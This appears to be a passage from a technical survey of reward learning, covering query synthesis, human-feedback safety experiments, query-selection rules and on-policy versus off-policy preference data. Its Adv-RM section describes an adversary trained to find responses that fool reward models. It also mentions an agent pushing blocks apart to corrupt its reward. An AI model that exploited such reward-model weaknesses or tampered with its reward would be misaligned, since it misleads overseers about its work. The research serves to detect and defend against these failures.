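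The third task, a car-racing video game, had no such change in the environment, and ReQueST still achieved more true reward than both baselines. The baselines' queries were too similar and rarely showed the car leaving the road, so their reward models couldn't reliably distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving. An agent's own trajectories can therefore contain too few failures even when the environment doesn't change.

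ReQueST also clearly beat random sampling from its own generative model in Car Racing. In the other two tasks, it mainly learned faster, perhaps because random points on a small square soon land in the trap anyway.

Removing the acquisition functions one at a time showed that their value depends on the task. Uncertainty mattered for digits and navigation. In Car Racing, removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance most, because that search supplied most of the rare unsafe states. Novelty helped with digits at first, but after enough queries the results were better without it. The images selected for novelty were far from the labelled ones by the distance measure, but they looked like the same few digits repeated.

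### How realistic a query should be

Each of the three tasks had a different best value of $\lambda$. An intermediate value worked best for digits, where somewhat unrealistic images were informative.

In navigation, the researchers tried only zero and full realism, and zero was essential. They expected this result, having built the task as a check on the method. Each query was a single step from the starting corner of a square with sides of length 1, and the agent can move at most 0.01 per step. Fully realistic queries therefore couldn't get near the trap, while unrealistic ones could place the agent inside it. Longer realistic trajectories might have reached the trap too, so the result is weak evidence about whether impossible behaviour is worth labelling in general.

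Full realism worked best in Car Racing. With $\lambda = 0$, the novelty search went to the blank white area beyond the edge of the map, which no test would involve. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* adds that people may find such clips hard to interpret. The experiment couldn't measure that difficulty, because a program supplied the labels in all three tasks. Even in the realistic setting, the search produced incomprehensible clips until the researchers made each one begin from a real state.

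Each result also comes from only three random seeds. The labels were classes rather than comparisons, which makes synthesised queries easier to use. A class label on the trap immediately fixes its reward at −10, while a version of ReQueST that used comparisons would need crossing pairs.

### Human labellers in three dimensions

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge. In another, it must not touch two blocks, because the distance between them sets the reward a standard agent receives and moving them corrupts that reward.

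Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to go everywhere while avoiding the dangers. A model was trained on their 15,000 recordings to predict what the agent will see next. A contractor then watched the model's clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The next 200 came from a search for the highest and lowest predicted reward, so this version of ReQueST used only two of the four acquisition functions.

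In the arena with the edge, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the unsafe events in ReQueST's training were slips by contractors during exploration. The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the standard agent, which had the true reward, ate all three. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed them apart to get a permanently high reward, and only ReQueST learned the task.

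Rahtz and colleagues also deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the predictive model and collected new curves. The final agent was about as safe as before. The labeller evidently didn't need to see a fall, because clips of the agent close to the edge gave the same information. This depends on there being a recognisable state just before the unsafe one, and they point out that there is no such state before a robot drops a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

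It is unknown how much the search itself contributed, because no experiment left out the optimised clips. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves, but those were drawn from the random and optimised clips together.

Useful events are scarce in random behaviour. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When the researchers used class labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed one apple per episode. For the curves, they corrected the imbalance during training so that about 40% of each batch showed the agent close to an apple and 30% showed it close to a danger. A developer can therefore change the mix that a reward model trains on without collecting new labels, provided that the data already contains the rare cases.

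Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's error on held-out clips poorly predicted the agent's performance. One reason they give is that random and optimised clips don't contain the same states as the agent's later behaviour. Another is that the clips were of poor quality. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero when they couldn't see what was happening.

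Most of the labour went into the predictive simulator, with exploration taking 160 hours and reward labels taking 10. A team that trains many agents in the same environment could spread the simulator work across them, because the simulator doesn't depend on the task.

### Choosing from past experience

Selecting from trajectories that the agent has already produced requires no simulator, and every clip shows something the agent actually did. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several selection rules for PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot. Each rule chose pairs from a random batch drawn from the replay buffer, and a program labelled the chosen pairs.

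| Rule | Which pairs it picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random ones | The baseline |
| Disagreement | Those on which an ensemble's predictions vary most | Better than uniform |
| Entropy | Those for which a single model's prediction is closest to 50–50 | Better than uniform |
| Coverage | A spread-out set, so that no candidate is far from a chosen pair | No better than uniform |
| Hybrid | A spread-out set from among the most uncertain pairs | Worse than uncertainty alone |

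Coverage also slowed the selection. It may have brought no improvement because the rule repeatedly adds a pair that is far from all those chosen so far, which favours outliers. If 99 candidates show similar gaits and one shows the robot twitching on its back, the rule picks the odd one early, whether or not the policy will ever do that again.

When Lee and colleagues let the program label two clips as equally good, it did so more often for pairs that the uncertainty rules picked, yet those rules produced better walkers. Ties are still useful under the Bradley–Terry model because they pull the two clips' scores together, which matters most when the ensemble disagrees about which score is higher.

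These results are compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that disagreement led PEBBLE to waste labels on abandoned behaviour. *B-Pref* compares ways of ranking pairs from the whole buffer, while Hu and colleagues changed which part of the buffer the pairs came from. Choosing pairs by disagreement can work better than choosing at random from the same poor pool, but still worse than choosing at random from a better pool.

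DUO combines the two ideas by ranking pairs within a relevant pool. It outperforms QPA on most tasks. Because QPA picks its queries at random from recent trajectories, this comparison is the closest available measure of how much DUO gains over random choice.

A selection rule can only pick behaviour that is already in the buffer, so PEBBLE begins with a phase without labels, in which the agent learns to visit as wide a range of states as possible. It does this by maximising the entropy of the states it visits, which is highest when it visits all of them equally often. Lee and colleagues used this phase with every method they tested, so their results don't show how much it helps.

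### Steering the agent towards informative behaviour

An agent with a learned model of its environment can also plan to produce informative trajectories and then carry them out. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, do this with ensembles that predict the reward, the next state and the long-run value. At each step the planner imagines many sequences of $H$ actions and looks for those with the highest

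$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu_r + \lambda_r\sigma_r + \lambda_d\sigma_d\right) + \gamma^H\left(\mu_q + \lambda_q\sigma_q\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu_q$ is the predicted value after the last planned step. The $\sigma$ terms measure the ensembles' uncertainty about the reward ($r$), the environment's dynamics ($d$) and the value ($q$). The agent takes the first action of its plan and then plans again.

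The method automatically adjusts its three $\lambda$ constants, which, unlike the one in ReQueST, set how much the agent favours the unknown. The method needs no constant for realism because the agent actually performs the behaviour that labellers later compare. For the same reason, it can't be used to learn about a fall down a staircase without risking the fall.

To select queries, UBP2 ranks pairs of segments from the whole replay buffer and prioritizes those with both high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty. Once the labels run out, a separately trained policy replaces the planner.

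Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, again using a program as the labeller. The table gives success rates averaged over tasks and over training, so a method that learns sooner scores higher even if others later catch up.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| Without reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5 |
| Without value uncertainty in planning | 74.3 |
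| Without dynamics uncertainty in planning | 69.8 |
| Without the query-selection rule | 69.3 |
| Without any of the four | 62.6 |

The query-selection rule, which picks promising results to ask about, adds about 7 points, and dynamics uncertainty, which encourages exploration of unfamiliar physics, adds about 6. Removing reward uncertainty from the planner lowers performance by only 0.6 points, which is too little to separate from noise, since the ablations used five runs per task and the standard errors on the harder tasks often exceed 10 points. Reward uncertainty may add little to the planner because the query rule already takes it into account.

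Planning alone contributed little. The version without any of the four components scored 62.6%, while two methods with no model of the environment scored 60.8% and 61.6%. Nabail and colleagues describe this stripped-down version as similar in concept to MoP-RL, a 2023 method that plans with a dynamics model trained in advance and also relies on human demonstrations.

They also replaced their query rule with the disagreement and entropy rules, and both did worse on the difficult tasks. With the entropy rule, the arm's success rate at opening a door was 0.1%, although the same kind of rule had beaten random choice on the four-legged robot. This may be because a prediction is closest to 50–50 when two clips have equal scores, including when both are equally bad. Early in a hard task, nearly all the clips are failures, and an entropy rule can use the whole labelling budget comparing them. Requiring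 a high predicted reward directs the labels towards behaviour that the policy is likely to adopt next.

A theorem shows that, under idealised conditions, the total reward the planner loses to imperfect decisions grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that the errors in the value estimates also add up slowly. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty estimates from the neural-network ensembles they use in practice may not be well calibrated.

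### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

Any string of text is a possible response from a language model, so strange responses are easy to produce without a simulator. It is harder to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, has no human labellers in its loop.

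The adversarial policy starts as an ordinary chat model and trains by reinforcement learning against two reward models: the target, $R_1$, and a second one, $R_2$. For a response that the target scores above the chat model's average for that prompt, the adversary's reward is

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

A response below that threshold always gets a lower reward. The constant $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12 in the experiments, and both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 2 on the target and 1.5 on the second model gets a reward of −13, while one that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets 21. The adversary therefore learns to write text that scores above average on the target and far below average on the second model.

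A filter keeps the responses for which the gap between the two models is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for the chat model's own responses. Each one then becomes the loser in a new comparison with a response from the original chat model that the target scores above average, so every added pair is a crossing pair.

Bukharin and colleagues tried the attack on three large, highly ranked reward models and found a different weakness in each. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each response, judged 50 pairs per method. They agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively.

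These percentages also indicate how reliable the automatic labels are. If a developer used such pairs to retrain the third model, people would disagree with the label or call the two responses equally good in about a fifth of the pairs. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained were smaller. In a synthetic test, a large reward model replaced human judges and confirmed about 99% of the attacks on the training prompts.

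Optimising a policy for too long is a poor way to find such failures. In the same synthetic test, a policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced successful attacks on only about 8% of prompts, and many of its responses were good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

In the synthetic test, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with true quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation for the adversary's responses (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a strong reason to distrust a response when it is extreme, but only a weak one when it is moderate.

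Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and retrains the reward model from scratch. It then attacks the new reward model and repeats the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed. The table gives results on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, in percent.

| Category | Ordinary training | With adversarial pairs |
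|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Safety | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Overall | 83.3 | 84.0 |

The researchers also used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each reward model to keep, so small differences in these scores mean little. But there is no sign that the unusual pairs made the model worse at its usual task.

The effect on the policies was larger. A policy trained against the new reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that quality declines later and more gradually.

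Another method, RRM, adds comparisons with randomly chosen responses to other prompts. It was a strong baseline, but policies trained with Adv-RM were much more stable. Bukharin and colleagues tried RRM with two to five times as many added comparisons as the original dataset contained, so Adv-RM's targeted search probably achieved this stability with far fewer additions.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse. These pairs didn't replace any human labels, so a shortage of labels on ordinary responses can't explain the decline. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's responses are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them. For example, if every rejected response lacks punctuation, a reward model can fit all the new pairs by detecting full stops.

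Two rounds of attack and retraining also take about three times as many processor hours as ordinary RLHF. The method misses any response that both reward models overrate, a weakness it shares with UGDA. Shared mistakes are likely in the synthetic test, where the two models differed only in the random order of their training data. The attacks on large public models used a separately trained second model, which should have fewer errors in common with the target.

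## What mix works for language models?

Bukharin and colleagues had to train an adversary to find about 1,000 unusual pairs. Most developers of language models get out-of-distribution data more easily, from public sets of comparisons between other models' responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used set, covers about 60,000 prompts with responses from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. HelpSteer2 also includes some responses written by people. Developers who combine this data with comparisons of the policy's own responses have to decide how much of each to use.

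### When the reward model is implicit

Many experiments on this question use DPO, which has no separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. DPO uses this expression as its reward model. A response has a high implicit reward if the policy has become much more likely to give it than the starting model was.

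Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels when we put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the labels imply that the winner should lead by 1 point. The policy's odds of giving the winner rather than the loser then have to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If both responses have 100 tokens, a rise of about 5% in the probability of each winning token and a fall of about 5% for each losing token is enough.

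Findings about labels should mostly carry over from DPO to a separate reward model, because both methods minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs. Wrong labels and pairs with an easy shortcut are likely to harm both.

Findings from DPO about whose responses to include may not carry over to separate reward models. DPO directly raises the probability of the winning response, so if a stronger model wrote it, the policy partly learns to imitate that model. A separate reward model affects the policy only by scoring the policy's own responses, so it can't teach the policy a good answer that the policy never produces. We should therefore expect stronger models' responses to help DPO more than they help a separate reward model.

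### Testing an equal mixture

Earlier studies of on-policy and off-policy training often compared DPO on a fixed dataset with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the policy's own responses. These comparisons changed both the algorithm and the data. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the responses.

They started from two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 from the Tülu 3 project. The three main conditions differed as follows.

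- **Off-policy:** both responses in each pair came from the public dataset.
- **On-policy:** the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the pair consisted of the best and the worst.
- **Equal mixture:** the responses came from the two sources with equal probability.

A reward model with 27 billion parameters, rather than human judges, chose the winning responses. Every condition used one epoch of training on the same number of pairs, so off-policy pairs replaced on-policy ones. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of $w$ at 0, 0.5 and 1. The term "on-policy" is slightly inaccurate, though, because the responses came from the starting model and DPO changed the policy during training.

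The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to 805 prompts against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long responses. HyPO and DPO-Mix-P combine data in more complicated ways.

| Training data or method | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
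| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Equal mixture | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The off-policy and on-policy conditions always score within a point of each other, but the equal mixture beats both in every column. The mixture also has the highest average on eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and common sense, though it leads the better single source by only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

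Li and Khashabi report average gains on AlpacaEval 2 of 6.03 points over the single sources and 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P. Both figures match the averages for the Tülu model alone. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 and 1.8 points.

With 805 prompts, a win rate of 28% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if we treat each comparison as an independent win or loss. The mixture's lead of 1.5 points over off-policy data in the third column could therefore be due to chance. The consistency across columns is better evidence, though all four use the same test prompts.

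Li and Khashabi also varied the ratio of on-policy to off-policy data on UltraFeedback while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. An even split gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results for both models. They reported the results in a chart without exact values, and the error bars showed no clear pattern in variability across mixtures. They note that Ball and colleagues' 2023 study of ordinary reinforcement learning also found that an even split generally worked best.

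It is unclear how many of the mixture's pairs contain one response from each source. Li and Khashabi describe the training set as the union of the on-policy and off-policy datasets, which suggests that both responses in a pair came from the same source. But their summary of the sampling could also mean that each response was drawn separately, in which case half the pairs would combine sources. Pairs that combine sources determine the offset between them, so it would be useful to compare the two arrangements directly.

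### Which tasks each kind of data helps

Li and Khashabi used a language model to sort the AlpacaEval 2 prompts into 16 categories, then examined four of them. Llama scored higher with on-policy data than with off-policy data on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points). It scored higher with off-policy data on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). The equal mixture balanced performance across the two groups of tasks.

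The pattern may reflect what a policy needs to learn in each domain. A policy that makes algebra mistakes needs to learn which of its own solutions are wrong, and pairs of those solutions show this. Two solutions from other models may contain errors the policy would never make. In creative writing, many quite different responses can be good, but a policy's own samples may all resemble each other. Stories from other models can then add variety.

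The evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks from the averages. If the prompts were spread evenly, each category would have about 50, and a win rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 6 points. The differences on writing and recommendations are well below that. Li and Khashabi did check whether length could explain the results, and found no growing advantage for on-policy data as responses got longer.

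### Better responses or just more varied ones?

Off-policy data might help simply because it is varied. To test this, Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more diverse, either by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, or by repeatedly asking for a response unlike the previous ones. They then trained the policy on the best and worst of four responses.

| Source of variety | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Average reward of the responses |
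|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.9 | −9.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.2 | −10.8 |
| Asking for different responses | 21.4 | −10.8 |
| Equal mixture | 29.4 | −3.4 |

None of these alternatives matched the mixture. Manual inspection showed that most of the diverse responses were worse than ordinary samples. The mixture's much higher average reward suggests that the other models' responses were better as well as different.

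Li and Khashabi's filtering experiment supports this. They trained on between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by one of four rules: high total reward, high probability under the starting model, a large gap between winner and loser, or low similarity between the two responses. Choosing by reward worked best at every size except 50%. They then combined the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of on-policy data, which improved on the unfiltered mixture.

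Both of those mixtures were half out-of-distribution, so $w$ alone doesn't determine the result here either. However, the same reward model selected the high-quality pairs and supplied the training labels, so responses that it scores too highly would pass the filter and then win their comparisons.

### HyPO and DPO-Mix-P

HyPO, which Song and colleagues proposed alongside their coverage theory, uses off-policy pairs for the preference comparisons and responses sampled from the current policy during training for the KL penalty. The penalty applies to responses whose probability has grown too far above the starting model's, which guards against DPO's drift towards unlabelled responses. The sampled responses need no labels, so all of HyPO's labelled data is out-of-distribution.

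The equal mixture, in which half of the labelled comparisons show the starting model's behaviour, beat HyPO by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The labels on the model's own responses evidently added something that HyPO's penalty didn't, although the penalty alone accounted for much of the improvement over off-policy DPO in three of the four columns.

DPO-Mix-P, which Shi, Zhou and Du introduced in 2024, uses no responses from other models. It samples from two distributions built from the current policy and the starting model:

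$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$$

both rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model was four times as likely to give response B as response A, and training has reversed those odds to 4 to 1 in favour of A. The distribution on the left favours A by 16 to 1, while the one on the right gives A and B equal probability.

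The left-hand distribution therefore continues in the direction training is already moving. It serves as an exploration policy, one meant to produce informative responses to label, and as a low-compute prediction of the next policy. If training has begun to favour bad responses, sampling this way would expose the trend early enough for labels to correct it.

DPO-Mix-P was better than on-policy DPO in every column, but the equal mixture was better still. Extrapolating from a policy's own behaviour may not substitute for responses from a different model, because an 8-billion-parameter model can't reach GPT-4's level by exaggerating its own recent changes.

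### Mixing data for a separate reward model

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how mixing affects a separate reward model. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote a pair of responses to each of about 5,000 medical prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote another pair. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one kind of pair or both, then used them to train policies with reinforcement learning.

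GPT-4.1 compared the policies' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench scored the policies' responses against criteria from medical experts.

| Comparisons used for the reward model | Win rate (%) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own responses | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Gemini's responses | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7 | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on Gemini's responses alone produced the worst policy on both measures, even though those responses were better than the policy's own. A reward model trained on pairs of excellent answers learns to distinguish between them, but the policy's answers differ from one another in other ways. Adding Gemini's responses to the policy's own raised the win rate by about 4 points and left the HealthBench score unchanged.

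Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model learned superficial features from the extra data that a language-model judge rates highly. GPT-4.1 both labelled the training pairs and judged the policies, so a policy could raise its win rate by matching GPT-4.1's preferences more closely, without improving its medical content.

The mixture apparently combined both full sets, which would give it twice as many comparisons as either source alone. The extra pairs didn't replace any on-policy labels, so the unchanged HealthBench score is more discouraging for off-policy data than it looks. However, with 1,000 test prompts, the differences in win rate are only about twice their standard error. Zhang and colleagues report the policies' performance but not the reward models' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the Gemini pairs made the reward model less accurate on the policy's own responses.

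Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied both the reward model and the policy. Their reward model, Qwen3-32B, generates reasoning about a solution before judging whether it is correct. To train it, they sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the policy, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and labeled them using GPT-OSS-120B. After balancing correct and incorrect solutions, they had 18,774 examples.

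The policy initially averaged 35.2% on five mathematics competitions. Training against the on-policy reward model raised this to 43.4%. The best conventional reward model raised it to 36.1%, and Qwen3-32B, used as the judge without any reward-model training, raised it to 41.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from using a large reasoning model as the judge. Training that judge on the policy's own solutions added 1.5 points, or 2.1 points when the judge could also see a reference answer.

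Aggarwal and colleagues also trained judges on solutions from other models. These judges improved on their own validation data but did not lead to better policies. This result agrees with Li and Khashabi's finding that on-policy data helps most with mathematics. However, the result concerns labels of correct or incorrect rather than preferences, and a judge of essays may depend less on having seen a particular model's mistakes.

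### A small labelling budget

In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked which responses to label when labels are scarce. They started with Llama 2 7B and about 3,000 existing examples of instructions and responses, which they call seed data.

1. They fine-tuned the policy on good seed examples.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each of up to 16,800 new prompts.
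3. GPT scored a small selection of the responses from 0 to 5, with a justification for each score.
4. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on these judgements to make an evaluator.
5. The evaluator scored the remaining responses, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest for each prompt.

For the off-policy version, GPT scored the seed examples instead, and the evaluator learned from those scored examples. The table shows the change in three test scores relative to the fine-tuned policy. Chen and colleagues ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

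| Data for the evaluator | GPT labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | About 3,000 | +0.84 | +0.02 | +0.66 |
| Random on-policy | 400 | +0.61 | −0.83 | +0.19 |
| Random on-policy | 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| Random on-policy | 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| Random on-policy | 4,800 | +0.86 | +1.20 | −0.23 |
| On-policy, varied prompts | 1,700 | +1.33 | +1.26 | +0.54 |

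With 1,200 labels, random on-policy data did better than the seed data on two of the three tests, for less than half the labelling cost. The last row shows an active-learning rule that selects prompts as different from each other as possible. It did better than random selection at the same budget, but by less than the typical variation between training runs, which was often more than half a point.

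The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the policy's own responses. Almost all the seed examples had high scores, so Chen and colleagues could use only 200 of them in a balanced training set. The seed prompts also came from a different source than the prompts the evaluator had to judge. When the seed scores were already known, so that GPT had to label only a balanced selection, the seed data did better than 400 on-policy labels.

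A fairer test used 200 examples of each kind and measured the policy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When the policy answered without writing out its reasoning, the seed-trained evaluator lowered the score by 5.7 points and the on-policy one raised it by 1.3. With written reasoning, the changes were +0.2 and −0.2. On-policy labels thus seem to have prevented a drop in the score when the policy answered without written reasoning, but made little difference when it wrote its reasoning out.

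AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as the budget for on-policy labels grew from 1,200 to 4,800, even though the evaluator's accuracy on validation data kept rising. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is overoptimisation and that the noise in a weaker evaluator guards against it.

Chen and colleagues also tried SPIN, a method that needs no labels because it always treats a human-written response as the winner and the policy's own response as the loser. It did badly with only 3,000 examples. A variant that used the policy's lowest-scoring response as the loser failed too. They conclude that the problem lay in always using the human-written seed responses as winners, whichever losers they chose.

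Every SPIN pair is a crossing pair in which the human-written response wins. A policy can reduce the loss by learning what distinguishes human text from its own, including irrelevant differences in style. This is an extreme form of the headline shortcut described earlier. The original version of SPIN used 50,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues note that it relies on a large dataset to avoid overfitting.

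### Learning from stronger models without copying their style

Responses from stronger models are attractive because a policy rarely produces excellent responses itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that these are the responses a reward model most needs to judge correctly. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and let $f$ convert true quality into the reward model's score. They assume that $f$ may put responses in the wrong order but leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ then produces a policy whose average true quality is a weighted average over the scores:

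$$\int_0^1 h(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du \qquad\text{with}\qquad h(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of a response with score $u$. The weight $h(u)$ rises exponentially with the score. With $\beta = 0.2$, the top tenth of scores has 40% of the total weight and the bottom tenth has 0.4%.

In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a reward model that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly came close to the ideal result once the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. A developer could collect responses that good for labeling by sampling many times from the policy and keeping the best. Finding one response in the top 1% takes 100 samples on average, and a stronger model can supply such responses with far fewer.

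The formula doesn't show that another model's excellent responses can replace the policy's own. It assumes that the reward model's score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This rules out errors based on style, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the disappointing results with Gemini's responses.

They solve this by extracting criteria from the strong responses instead of training on them directly. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted yes-or-no questions. It then compares two strong responses and adds questions that capture how they differ. During training, a smaller model checks each of the policy's responses against the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of questions answered "yes".

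In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 identified that only one of them recommended an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. After the scan and other details were added to the rubric, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27. A response earns the points for the scan regardless of its style or which model wrote it.

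On the medical prompts, rubrics written without example responses gave a win rate of 21.7% and a HealthBench score of 0.300. Refining them with four pairs of strong responses from various models raised these to 34.4% and 0.351, well above all three conventional reward models. Refining them with one pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, barely changed the win rate and lowered the HealthBench score to 0.291.

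The same responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro can therefore hurt or help a reward model, depending on what it can learn from them. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from its medical knowledge rather than from the off-policy responses. But GPT-4.1 had the same knowledge when it wrote rubrics without seeing any responses, and those rubrics did no better than an ordinary on-policy reward model.

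### What developers disclose

Some published recipes combine in-distribution and out-of-distribution responses. The Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI trained its models with DPO on pairs that included responses from its own fine-tuned model and from other models. The team released the preference dataset, but its labels come from AI ratings rather than human preferences.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated rounds of DPO with two policies. The main policy is meant to give the best response, while an exploration policy is meant to give responses that differ informatively from the main policy's without moving too far from them. In practice, the researchers approximated this by sampling several responses and pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one.

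This recipe generates new responses in every round, but a reward model labels them. Chen and colleagues note that the reward models in *RLHF Workflow* were trained on a large mixture of existing datasets. The policy therefore trains on in-distribution pairs but still depends on off-policy data through their labels, which may be unreliable because the reward model learned from other models' responses.

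Less is public about commercial models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Meta and Anthropic described collecting new comparisons as their models improved, but their accounts don't show what share of on-policy data works best.

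Lambert considers on-policy data important even though the need for it is poorly documented. He argues mainly that each model has its own writing patterns, so comparisons from a closely related model are more reliable for the outputs that matter during optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, showing that once the policy has moved, fitting a reward model to the old distribution gives an inconsistent estimate of the reward model's parameters. Such an estimate doesn't approach the right values even with unlimited data from that distribution.

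Lambert also cites *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, as evidence that on-policy data matters more than popular datasets of other models' responses. But its main finding is that a policy can do significantly worse when its reward model was built from a base model of another family, even if that reward model scores well on the benchmark. A developer could build the reward model from the policy's own family and still train it entirely on other models' responses, or use another family and train on the policy's responses. Testing all four combinations of model family and data source would show how much of the benefit comes from the data.

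## How can one tell that the mix is wrong?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it scores the winner higher in pairs set aside before training. They normally choose these pairs at random, so the test has the same share of out-of-distribution trajectories as the training data and can't show that this share is wrong.

Suppose a developer labels pairs of a summariser's own summaries and pairs of other models' summaries, and tries two mixes of them. The accuracies in this invented example are percentages.

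| Out-of-distribution share ($w$) | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on other models' pairs | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 80 | 72.0 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 90 | 80.4 |

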